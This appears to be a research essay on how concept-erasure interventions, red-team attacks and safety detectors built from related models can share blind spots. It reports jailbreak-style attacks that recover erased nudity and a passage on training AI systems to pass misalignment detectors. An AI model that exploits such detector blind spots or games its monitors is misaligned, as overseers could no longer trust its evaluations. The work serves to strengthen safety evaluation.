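# Shared blind spots between safety interventions and the classifiers that certify them

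## The intervention, the attack and the detector, and what they can share

Developers often want to remove something a model has already learned, so that an image generator stops producing nudity or a chatbot stops producing abuse. They make an *intervention*, which can mean editing the model's weights, filtering its training data or outputs, or training it against a score. Nobody can look at every output, so they then rely on a *detector*, a second model that classifies outputs in place of a person. Often somebody first attacks the altered system to try to bring the removed content back, so that the detector has hard cases to count. Researchers frequently build the intervention, the attack and the detector from the same small set of public models. If those models share a weakness, unwanted content can survive the intervention and get past the detector for the same reason, making the removal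 look more complete than it is.

Researchers often test safety interventions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a downloadable model that generates images from text prompts. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published ESD, a method for removing nudity from the model, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). ESD retrains the model on the prompt "nudity" so that the word no longer steers images towards nudity. Gandikota's team checked the result by generating 4,703 images from risky prompts and running NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, on all of them.

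In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on the ESD version of the model. Ring-A-Bell, which composes prompts from a numerical representation of the forbidden concept without access to the generator's weights, succeeded 45.68% of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the weights, succeeded 76.35% of the time.

The model also failed without any attack. Komaei Koma and colleagues took 200 ordinary nudity prompts, ran each from 20 random starting points, and had two detectors score the 4,000 images. Five people labelled a separate set of 2,000 images, made the same way from 100 prompts.

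| Share of images counted as nude | Original model | After ESD |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67.5% | 5.3% |
| Open-NSFW2 (another nudity detector) | 85.2% | 12.8% |
| People | 90.0% | 24.0% |

So ESD leaves nudity in one image in nineteen, one in eight or one in four, depending on who counts.

### Encoders, erasers and scorers

An *encoder* is a network that turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, which OpenAI trained so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. CLIP can be reused for many tasks. For example, to decide whether a picture shows a parachute or a bird, you can compare its embedding with those of the words "parachute" and "bird" and choose the closer one, with no further training.

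Stable Diffusion uses CLIP too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three parts. A text encoder, typically CLIP's, turns the prompt into an embedding. A second network starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the embedding. A decoder then turns the result into a picture.

*Concept erasure* means changing such a generator, or steering it as it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. Kim and Qi sort the methods into those that retrain the model gradually, those that calculate the change to the weights in one go, and those that leave the weights alone and intervene during generation. They write the retraining approach as

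$$\min_\theta \; \lVert \Phi_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{erase}}) - \Phi_0(z_t, c_{\text{target}}) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\Phi_0$ is the original noise-removing network, $\Phi_\theta$ is the retrained one, and $z_t$ is the partly denoised picture. Training pushes the new network to respond to the forbidden embedding $c_{\text{erase}}$ (such as the one for "Van Gogh") as the old one responded to a harmless embedding $c_{\text{target}}$ ("artist"). The procedure therefore represents the concept to erase as an embedding, usually a CLIP one. If a quite different embedding can produce the same picture, this formula does not directly prevent it from doing so.

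For text, the usual detector is a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely readers are to find a passage abusive. Many researchers have relied on a single free service, Perspective API, which closes on 31 December 2026 according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. They have used it to label and filter training data and to evaluate the resulting models.

Developers train a *reward model* on human preferences between answers so that it can score new ones. They can then train a language model to produce higher-scoring answers, or use *best-of-n*, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does select for whatever the reward model overrates. If the reward model gives high scores to some kind of bad answer, a larger n gives that kind more chances to appear and be selected, and a judge that also overrates it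 will not flag the problem.

The detector's *miss rate* is the share of unwanted outputs that it passes as clean, and a *false alarm* is a harmless output that it flags. *Leakage* is the unwanted content that the system still produces after the intervention, or that an attacker can still get out of it, whether or not any detector flags it. A *shared blind spot* is a set of unwanted outputs that the intervention fails to remove and the detector fails to flag, for the same reason. The definition requires the same reason because two unrelated tools with high miss rates will miss many of the same outputs by chance.

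### Degrees of shared ancestry

Two models have *shared ancestry* when they come from the same weights, pretraining run, training data or labels. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training on general data, before anyone adapts the model to a task.) From the closest tie to the loosest, the degrees are:

1. The same model does both jobs. In one of their checks, Komaei Koma and colleagues let NudeNet guide the erasure and also count the failures.
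2. Both use the same encoder, with a different final layer on top. Whatever the encoder leaves out of the embedding, neither final layer can put back. Q16, a detector of harmful images that consists of CLIP plus some learned prompts, would have this relation to an erasure that a CLIP classifier had guided.
3. Both come from the same pretraining run, but their networks differ, because of later fine-tuning or because the run produced more than one network. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Q16 have this tie: one reads prompts through CLIP's text half, the other reads pictures through its image half.
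4. Separate pretraining runs used the same data, or largely the same data.
5. Only the labels or the definition of harm are common. Two otherwise unrelated networks can learn from the same annotators, or work from the same list of body parts.

There is some evidence that closeness matters in roughly this order. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of the small model Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and asked judges to compare the two copies. They measured how far a judge's win rate for the copy trained on answers from itself or a related model (the "teacher") exceeded the average of the two judges' rates, as a proportion of that average. The excess was 23.6% when the teacher and judge were the same model, and 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts, when the teacher had learned from the judge's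 outputs. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was from the same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% when the judge was from an older series by the same company.

The gradient is neat, but it measures favouritism between two answers, which is quite different from missing harmful content. It also comes from one pair of companies. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, using the same model as teacher and judge, the results for the Mistral student models showed no favouritism (−0.1%).

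Known ancestry doesn't explain every shared error either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes when they shared neither. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they share ancestry. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because each reasoned its way to the answer, because both were trained on the test, or because they inherited the same habits.

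### Circular evaluation

People who use language models as judges already recognise a fault close to the top of this list, *circular evaluation*, in which the evaluator's signal shapes the system it later evaluates. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* on 60 search systems from TREC, a long-running series of retrieval competitions. They re-sorted each system's results with Umbrela, a language-model judge of relevance, then scored the new rankings with both Umbrela's labels and human labels.

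Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1 by Umbrela's labels, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels. The two sets of labels disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs before the re-sorting and in 18% afterwards. The example is useful because the re-sorting did improve the systems by human labels too, but by less than Umbrela's labels indicated.

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), on the automatic grading of reports, warns that this circularity can arise by accident, through a common underlying model or even a similar prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues guarded against it in their main experiments by using NudeNet to guide the erasure and Open-NSFW2 to count the failures. Using separate tools removes the direct circularity, but even with no signal passing between them, the tools can still share a blind spot if their errors have a common cause.

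### The hypothesis

Let $m_0$ be the detector's miss rate on the system's unwanted outputs before the intervention, and $m_1$ its miss rate on the unwanted outputs that survive. The hypothesis has two parts:

- $m_1 > m_0$: the detector misses a larger share of what survives than it missed before.
- The rise, $m_1 - m_0$, is larger when detector and intervention are related than when they are not.

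An intervention is best at removing what its encoder represents well, so what remains tends to be what that encoder represents badly. A detector with the same encoder is worst at catching those cases. How much this makes the final count look better than it should depends on how strongly the intervention's errors correlate with the detector's.

Measuring a detector's miss rate requires an *anchor*, a measure of the truth from outside the group of judges under test, such as human labels. The Stable Diffusion case has one, if we assume that the annotators' rates carry over to the images the detectors scored. For the original model, annotators found nudity in 90% of images and NudeNet flagged 67.5%, so NudeNet missed at least 25% of the nude images. It missed at most 36%, the rate if every harmless image set off a false alarm. After ESD, annotators found nudity in 24% of images and NudeNet flagged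 5.3%, so its miss rate was at least 78%. Open-NSFW2's miss rate rose from between 5% and 16% to at least 47%.

That fits the first part of the hypothesis. But neither detector had any role in ESD, and the result could arise without the detectors and the intervention sharing anything, because erasure removes the blatant cases and leaves the marginal ones, which are harder for any detector to catch. So the hypothesis depends mainly on the evidence for its second part.

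On the second part, however, the same paper's results mostly count against the idea that relatedness does harm. Komaei Koma and colleagues also retrained ESD and three other erasure methods, using NudeNet to choose which random starting points to concentrate on. If relatedness did harm, NudeNet's count should have fallen faster than the human count. Instead, the gap nearly closed for ESD, with NudeNet flagging 2.3% of images and people flagging 2.8%. NudeNet's count rose as a fraction of the human count for three of the four methods and fell for the fourth, Receler, from 19% to 12%. This comparison is rough because it uses different samples. Open-NSFW2 flagged 5.0% of the images from the retrained ESD model, almost twice the rate people found in their sample, so false alarms or sampling luck clearly played some part.

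### Three rival explanations

A detector can have a high miss rate simply because it is weak. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested NudeNet and Q16 on nude images from an unaltered Stable Diffusion model. NudeNet missed 43% of them and Q16 missed 94%. A detector that misses 94% before any erasure will certify almost any erasure, and its miss rate can hardly rise any further.

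CLIP's embeddings apparently contained the information needed to detect nudity, so Q16's poor result seems to come from how it uses them. Liu and colleagues ran a simpler CLIP test on the same collection, which checked whether each image was closer to "nude" or to "properly dressed". It missed 0.6% of the nude images, though its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged roughly 44% of the others. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests that Q16 likely did poorly because its prompts target inappropriate content in general rather than nudity specifically.

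NudeNet's miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold, since raising the threshold can add misses but never remove them. That paper counts an image as nude when NudeNet's confidence reaches 0.8, a deliberately strict setting to limit false alarms. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6, and *VisualErase* (2026) uses 0.45.

The outputs may also have become too degraded to recognise. Erasure can damage an image, and the damage can mislead a detector in either direction. When Komaei Koma and colleagues added random noise to images, NudeNet's average confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.25, although the noise was not meant to remove nudity. *VisualErase* found the opposite error under one attack, where NudeNet flagged 30.5% of cases but a stricter evaluation, which asked whether explicit anatomy was recognisable, found none. Before counting a miss, evaluators therefore need to establish that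 the image still contains recognisable nudity. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) describes NudeNet as the field's standard evaluator but, citing its limits on synthetic images, switches to a judge built on a multimodal language model. That judge may well be a stronger detector, but its broad pretraining also raises questions about its ancestry.

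Finally, intervention and detector may share a definition of harm without sharing any representation of it. *Beyond Text Prompts* counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. Liu and colleagues count only breasts, genitals, buttocks and anuses, so an image of a barefoot man on a beach could count as a failure in one paper and a success in the other. Suppose the developers of an erasure method and of a detector both use the shorter list, while an annotator uses the longer one. The annotator will find images that got past both, and the pattern will look just like a shared blind spot, even if the two networks share no weights or data. Switching to a detector from an unrelated model family would not fix this, because it would miss the same images if its developers used the same list.

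## How overlapping errors make removal look more complete

Suppose an image generator makes 10,000 pictures from a fixed set of prompts, and 500 of them are unwanted. The detector flags 400 of the 500, so its miss rate is 20%, and it raises no false alarms. The developers then build an intervention with the same encoder as the detector. It removes 95% of the kinds of unwanted pictures that the detector can flag and none of the kinds that the detector misses.

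The developers generate 10,000 pictures again, and the detector flags 20, down 95% from 400. But it still misses 100 unwanted pictures, so the true total has fallen from 500 to 120, a drop of only 76%. The detector's miss rate has risen from 20% (100 of 500) to 83% (100 of 120).

Knowing the original miss rate doesn't help much. An evaluator who knew it would divide 20 by 0.8 and estimate that 25 unwanted pictures remain, when 120 do. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) derive the general form of this mistake for language-model judges that grade AI agents. They simulated four agents and corrected each agent's score using the judge's true error rates on a separate calibration set. The corrected scores were still off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Kim and colleagues recommend checking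 error rates against the truth for each pairing of model and judge, because a judge tends to accept wrong answers it would also have given.

A second detector might also miss 20% of unwanted pictures, but independently of the first detector and the intervention. It would flag 400 pictures before the intervention and 96 of the 120 that remain afterward, correctly showing a fall of 76%. A detector closely related to the first would flag about 20 of the 120.

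The unrelated detector doesn't even need to be good. One that missed half of all unwanted pictures at random would go from 250 flags to 60, which is also a 76% fall. Random misses shrink both counts in proportion and leave the percentage alone. (False alarms would spoil this, by making the fall look smaller than it is.)

Most real pairs of tools presumably lie somewhere between unrelated and identical. For two judges that may accept the same false claim, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as

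$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The same formula works for an intervention and a detector that each miss 20% of unwanted pictures. They both miss $0.04+0.16\rho$ of the pictures, which is 20 of the original 500 if $\rho=0$ and 100 if $\rho=1$. If the 20 pictures that the intervention could have removed but didn't are a random draw from its 400, the example comes out like this:

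| Correlation between intervention's and detector's misses | Flagged before | Flagged after | Apparent fall | Miss rate on what survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 96 | 76% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 400 | 77 | 81% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 58 | 86% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 400 | 39 | 90% | 68% |
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 95% | 83% |

The true fall is 76% in every row, and the two error rates alone aren't enough to tell which row applies. Gorbett and colleagues point out that judges with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong on as many as 5%.

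Medical researchers have the same problem when they score a new test against an imperfect old one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical typhoid test that catches 80 of every 100 infected patients. The test is scored against blood culture, which catches 50 and gives no false positives. If the two tests err independently, the new one catches 40 of those 50 patients, so its sensitivity is measured as 80%, the correct figure. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, it catches 48 of the 50 and its sensitivity is measured as 96%, though it still misses 20 of every 100 infected patients. Storey and colleagues think the errors are unlikely to be fully independent in practice, because the tests rely on related biological markers.

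### An attack that searches in the same places

Suppose the developers also hire a red team, whose attack uses the same encoder to search for prompts that bring the unwanted content back. The attack fails, and the developers take this as further evidence that the content is gone.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that hidden unwanted content remains. If an attack can only find the kind of content that the detector flags, it is just as likely to fail whether or not hidden content remains, so its failure should leave your estimate at 50%. If an attack with an unrelated encoder would find hidden content 80% of the time when there is any, its failure should lower your estimate to 17%.

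Scoring the red team's results with the original detector can also hide successful attacks, because recovered content that the detector misses counts as a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that a red team finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low.

The problem gets worse if developers train the intervention against the detector. In an example from the blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one that wants what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers use the test only at the end and discard every AI that fails, half of those that pass are aligned. If they train the AI to pass the test, and misaligned AIs need only a small change to pass it, the post's guess is that about 10% of those that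 pass will be aligned, the same as with no test.

Similarly, some of the 380 pictures that stopped triggering the detector in the example above could still be unwanted. If 100 of them had changed only enough to escape it, 220 unwanted pictures would remain, but the detector would flag only 20.

One commenter on the post objected that the line between training and testing isn't so sharp, since the ordinary training objective may already be correlated with the test. Shared ancestry could cause this correlation.

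### Averaging several judges

An obvious remedy is to average several judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this helps when the judges give numerical scores. A judge's error is the gap between its score and the answer's true quality. Suppose that each of $J$ judges has errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of how widely they spread), and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the panel's mean error is then

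$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{(J-1)\rho}{J}\right).$$

Four judges with uncorrelated errors reduce the variance to $0.25\sigma^2$. With $\rho=0.5$, they reduce it only to $0.625\sigma^2$, as 1.6 independent judges would. Adding judges soon stops helping, since even a thousand at the same correlation would leave just over $0.5\sigma^2$. The formula is standard in survey statistics, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used the same reasoning to find that nine real judges were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones.

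To see why some error survives, write judge $j$'s error as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is the same for every judge and $u_j$ is that judge's own. The shared part $c$ is the *common-mode error*. *Disagreement* is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean score. If the parts are independent of each other, and the judges have no constant biases of their own, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

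Averaging shrinks the judges' own errors and leaves $c$ untouched. But $c$ moves all the scores up or down together, so it adds nothing to disagreement. Here are two invented panels of four judges, in which every judge has a total error variance of 1:

| | Mostly shared error | Mostly separate error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared part | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance of each judge's own part | 0.1 | 0.9 |
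| Average disagreement | 0.075 | 0.675 |
| Variance of the panel's mean error | 0.925 | 0.325 |

The judges on the first panel disagree much less, but the variance of their mean error is nearly three times as large. So agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right, unless you already know they don't share their errors.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

It would be convenient to find the common-mode error by analysing the scores more cleverly. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further information. Their proof is short. Judge $j$'s score for answer $a$ is

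$$r_j(a)=q(a)+b_j+e_j(a),$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b_j$ is a constant bias of that judge on the prompt, and the errors $e_j$ average zero over the possible answers.

1. Take any function $h(a)$ that also averages zero over the answers.
2. Imagine a second world in which the true quality is $q(a)+h(a)$ and every judge's error is $e_j(a)-h(a)$.
3. Add these up. The $h$ cancels, so every judge gives every answer exactly the same score as before.
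4. The errors still average zero, so the second world satisfies all the same assumptions.
5. Any statistic that you calculate from the scores, including disagreement, is therefore the same in both worlds. But the shared error differs between them by $h$, so no such statistic can tell you what it is.

For example, suppose every judge gives answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 4. Those scores may be correct. But the judges would also give them if A deserved 5, B deserved 7, and every judge overrated A by 3 and underrated B by 3. In that case, the panel would unanimously pick the worse answer.

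This is why an evaluator needs an anchor or an extra assumption. Gorbett and colleagues show that logic alone can give only a minimum for the error two judges share, though it needs no labels. They give each judge two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if the evaluator doesn't know which. If two judges both accept both claims, they share an error, and counting these cases gives the minimum.

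However, the minimum can be far too low. In their illustration, two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, but they also both accept the true claim in only 6 of those. In the other 4, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which is wrong but consistent, so the count leaves those pairs out. This method would also find no errors in a detector that gives each picture one score and flags those above a threshold, because such a detector can't call the same picture both nude and not nude.

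Another way to estimate the unseen cases is capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two detectors. Multiplying the two detectors' counts and dividing by the number of cases both flagged gives an estimated total. In the worked example, the original detector flags 20 pictures and the unrelated one flags 96, with 16 in common, so the estimate is $20\times96/16=120$, which is the correct total. But if the second detector is a close relative that flags the same 20 pictures, the estimate is 20, which omits all the hidden pictures. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which discusses the method for incomplete records of what AI agents did, describes dependence between the lists as the method's known failure and adds that the count always rests on an assumption the data can't test.

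An anchor has to be independent too. Sunkavalli (2026) shows in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* that an error affecting all judges and all anchors equally is mathematically indistinguishable from real quality. Even human labels can share the detector's errors if the annotators use the same narrow definition of nudity as its developers.

An anchor with random errors causes the opposite problem. When an evaluator subtracts the anchor's score from every judge's score, the anchor's mistakes enter all the judges' apparent errors and look like errors the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two anchors with unrelated errors.

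### Choosing the best of many answers

So far the judges have only been measuring. In best-of-n, their scores also decide which answer to keep. Suppose a developer picks the best of $K$ answers by the panel's mean score. Afrin and Shihab show that the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

$$\bar b+\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $\bar b$ is the panel's constant bias on the prompt, $v$ describes the spread of the panel's mean error, and the logarithm is the natural one.

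The winner's error can't be larger than the largest of the $K$ errors, so it is enough to put a limit on the largest. Call the errors $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The main assumption is that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance $v$. Formally, the average of $e^{\lambda z_k}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2v/2}$ for every $\lambda$. For positive $\lambda$, the exponential of the largest error is no bigger than the sum of all $K$ exponentials, and taking logarithms gives

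$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k z_k\right]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

The limit grows slowly with the number of answers. For the panel of four judges with $\rho=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, $v=0.625$ if the errors follow a bell curve. Leaving out the constant bias, the limit is then 2.08 for 32 answers, compared with 1.32 for four independent judges, and 2.94 for 1,024 answers. The winner can also be worse than the best available answer, by at most twice the limit on average, because the panel may overrate the winner and underrate the best answer. The constant bias doesn't affect this loss because it shifts every answer's score equally.

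This limit is an upper bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates the loss exactly for a simple model in which scores and quality follow bell curves. If the part of the score unrelated to quality varies as much as the part that tracks it, best-of-n loses about 29% of the improvement a perfect scorer would achieve. Quality still rises as you sample more answers, but by less than the scores do.

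The formula depends heavily on the assumption about large errors, which a shared blind spot could break. Suppose 1% of answers are bad but every judge rates them above all others. The chance that one of them is selected is 28% with 32 samples and nearly 100% with 1,024. The formula would still hold if $v$ were large enough to allow for these rare errors, but that value could be far larger than the variance measured on typical answers.

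*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss grows with the square root of the number of samples until it reaches a cap. Knowing only the scorer's average squared error isn't enough to rule these cases out. In such a case, going from 32 samples to 1,024 could multiply the loss by 5.7, compared with 1.4 under the slower formula.

Afrin and Shihab also assume that the answers come from a fixed distribution on which the judges' errors average zero. The answers don't have to be independent, and the search can even react to earlier scores, as long as, given everything that came before, the errors still average zero and their spread stays within the same limit. Training a model against the judges may well violate these conditions, because it moves the model towards answers on which nobody has calibrated the judges.

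### Crossing all three roles

This mathematics doesn't determine how large $\rho$ is for real interventions and detectors. The worked example also assumed that the intervention removed no hidden pictures, which may be too pessimistic, because an intervention that changes a generator's weights might remove more than its encoder can represent. If the intervention in the example had also removed 80% of the hidden pictures, 40 unwanted pictures would remain, and the true fall would be 92% against an apparent 95%, a gap few people would worry about.

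The Stable Diffusion figures in the previous section look similar to the example. If NudeNet raised no false alarms and the annotators' rates carry over, the nudity it could flag fell by 92% after ESD, while the nudity it missed fell by only 17%. But NudeNet was not used in ESD, so the gap may exist because the remaining pictures are hard for any detector, rather than because ESD and NudeNet share an origin.

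To separate these explanations, researchers could take three encoders pretrained separately on different data and use each one in each role: making the intervention, guiding the attack and detecting what remains. That gives 27 combinations. Two encoders wouldn't be enough, because at least two of the three roles would always share an encoder.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together, so it isn't enough to study the roles two at a time. Suppose three tools each fail on half of all cases, and any two of them fail together on a quarter, as they would if they were independent. All three could fail together on a quarter of the cases, or on none.

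The main comparison is between related and unrelated detectors. Write $m_{AB}$ for the miss rate of a detector with encoder B on what survives an intervention with encoder A. For each pair of encoders, researchers would calculate

$$\tfrac12\left[(m_{AA}+m_{BB})-(m_{AB}+m_{BA})\right].$$

Each encoder appears once as a related detector and once as an unrelated one, so a weak detector B raises both sides of the comparison equally. So does an intervention that leaves behind cases that are hard for every detector. The second part of the hypothesis, that relatedness makes the rise in misses larger, predicts a positive difference between the two sides. A result near zero would suggest that shared encoders add little, however much the miss rates rise after the intervention.

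Annotators would then have to label a random sample of the outputs by hand, including those that every detector passed as clean. If they only looked at flagged outputs, they could find false alarms but never a case that all the detectors missed. They shouldn't know the detectors' results, and the same written definition of what is unwanted should apply to both their labels and the detectors. They should also mark pictures that are too damaged to judge.

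This is practical if the prompts produce enough unwanted content. In the worked example, only 100 of the 9,980 pictures that the detector passed are unwanted, so a random sample of 100 passed pictures would have a 37% chance of containing none. But if about a quarter of the pictures are unwanted, as annotators found after ESD, 1,000 labelled pictures would include about 250 unwanted ones, enough to measure a miss rate to within roughly six percentage points. All three detectors can score the same pictures, so one round would need 1,000 labels for each of the nine combinations of intervention and attack, and for each of the three interventions without an attack, or 12,000 labels in total.

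Researchers can sample suspicious outputs for labeling more often than others, as long as they fix each output's chance of selection in advance and weight the labels accordingly. Ameur and colleagues show that such an audit gives an unbiased estimate of the rate even if the researchers' predictions about the labels are wrong. In their four-agent simulation, the largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points.

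One round wouldn't be enough, because thousands of pictures from a single altered generator are still evidence about only one intervention. Afrin and Shihab make this point about their own training experiments and recommend repeating the training from several random seeds. For judge panels, they also suggest comparing several levels of relatedness: models that share a pretrained checkpoint, models with different pretraining seeds, and models with different architectures or developers. The same comparison would help here, because a miss rate that rose steadily with relatedness would be harder to attribute to other causes than a single difference.

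Researchers have already run parts of this design. *aipsy-judge* (2026), on the psychological safety of chatbots, tested every pairing of three generators and three judges from the same three companies. This covers two roles but includes no intervention or attack. In a small experiment with one model and one environment, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one detector sometimes made others worse at telling bad behaviour from good.

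## Attributes removed from embeddings and recovered by a fresh classifier

The earliest controlled evidence comes from fairness research in 2018. An employer who screens applications by computer might not want the embeddings to reveal an applicant's race or gender, so researchers tried to remove such attributes and used a classifier to check that they were gone. These studies had a label for every item, so anyone could train a new classifier after the removal and measure its accuracy.

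### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network, the encoder, to turn tweets into embeddings. One classifier used the embedding for an ordinary task, such as predicting whether the tweet was happy or sad. A second classifier, the *adversary*, learned to predict the tweet author's race (inferred mainly from dialect and location), gender or age group, while the encoder learned to make it fail. The data were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

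The adversary's accuracy ended at around 50% for every attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same embeddings. They also trained one on embeddings from an encoder that had been trained without an adversary.

| Attribute (and main task) | New classifier, no removal | New classifier, after removal |
|---|---|---|
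| Race (sentiment) | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race (whether the tweet mentions another user) | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender (mentions) | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age (mentions) | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Removal appeared essentially complete in all four cases when judged by the adversary. But the recoverable signal, measured as the fresh classifier's accuracy above 50%, fell by 59% in the first row and only 16% in the gender row.

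Overfitting doesn't explain the gap. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the new classifier did slightly better at predicting race, with 59.7% accuracy. A larger adversary helped for gender and age but not for race, and using five adversaries at once lowered the figure in the first row to 54.8%. None of the methods Elazar and Goldberg tried removed the attributes completely. Rare words may be part of the reason, since the tweets that new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words, which gave the encoder fewer examples from which to learn what to remove.

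The new classifier had no advantage over the adversary in size, design or data. It succeeded because it learned from the finished embeddings, whereas the encoder had been trained to defeat the adversary. Using the adversary's score to judge whether the attribute had been removed would therefore be circular.

### Bias along one direction

The next example used a fixed formula instead of an adversary. In an embedding of single words, subtracting the numbers for "she" from those for "he" gives a direction. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far it lies along that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) set this distance to zero for words that should be neutral. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new embeddings that kept neutral words away from the gender direction and concentrated gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods did well on the measure,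 and the first was almost certain to because it directly changed the distance being measured.

In other tests, Gonen and Goldberg (2019, *Lipstick on a Pig*) took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male-biased and half female-biased, and sorted them into two clusters without using gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

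| Agreement with the words' original gender bias | Clustering | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| After zeroing the gender direction | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Ordinary embeddings, second method's baseline | 100% | 98.65% |
| Trained to isolate gender in one coordinate | 85.6% | 96.53% |

This is because most words kept their old neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". These were the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the figures would presumably be lower for ordinary words.

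I think the clustering result is the more damaging of the two, because sorting points by the nearer of two centres divides them with a flat boundary. So recovering the bias required only a different direction, not a sophisticated classifier.

### What LEACE guarantees

A natural response is to guard against every direction at once. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what this takes. A *linear* classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For an embedding $x$ and a label $z$, they prove that three conditions are equivalent:

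- Every number in $x$ has zero covariance with $z$, meaning that neither tends to rise or fall with the other.
- The average embedding is the same for every value of $z$.
- No linear classifier predicts $z$ with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

The second condition implies the third for any convex loss, such as squared error or the usual log loss. Replacing each item's linear score $b+w\cdot x$ with the average score for its class can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. The classes have the same average embedding, so they also have the same average score, and the replacement is a constant guess. Some constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear classifier.

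LEACE is a formula that meets these conditions with the smallest possible change to the embeddings, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions that covary with the label, and reverses the rescaling.

The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common. The label is 1 when the numbers differ (exclusive-or).

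| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label | $(x_1-x_2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

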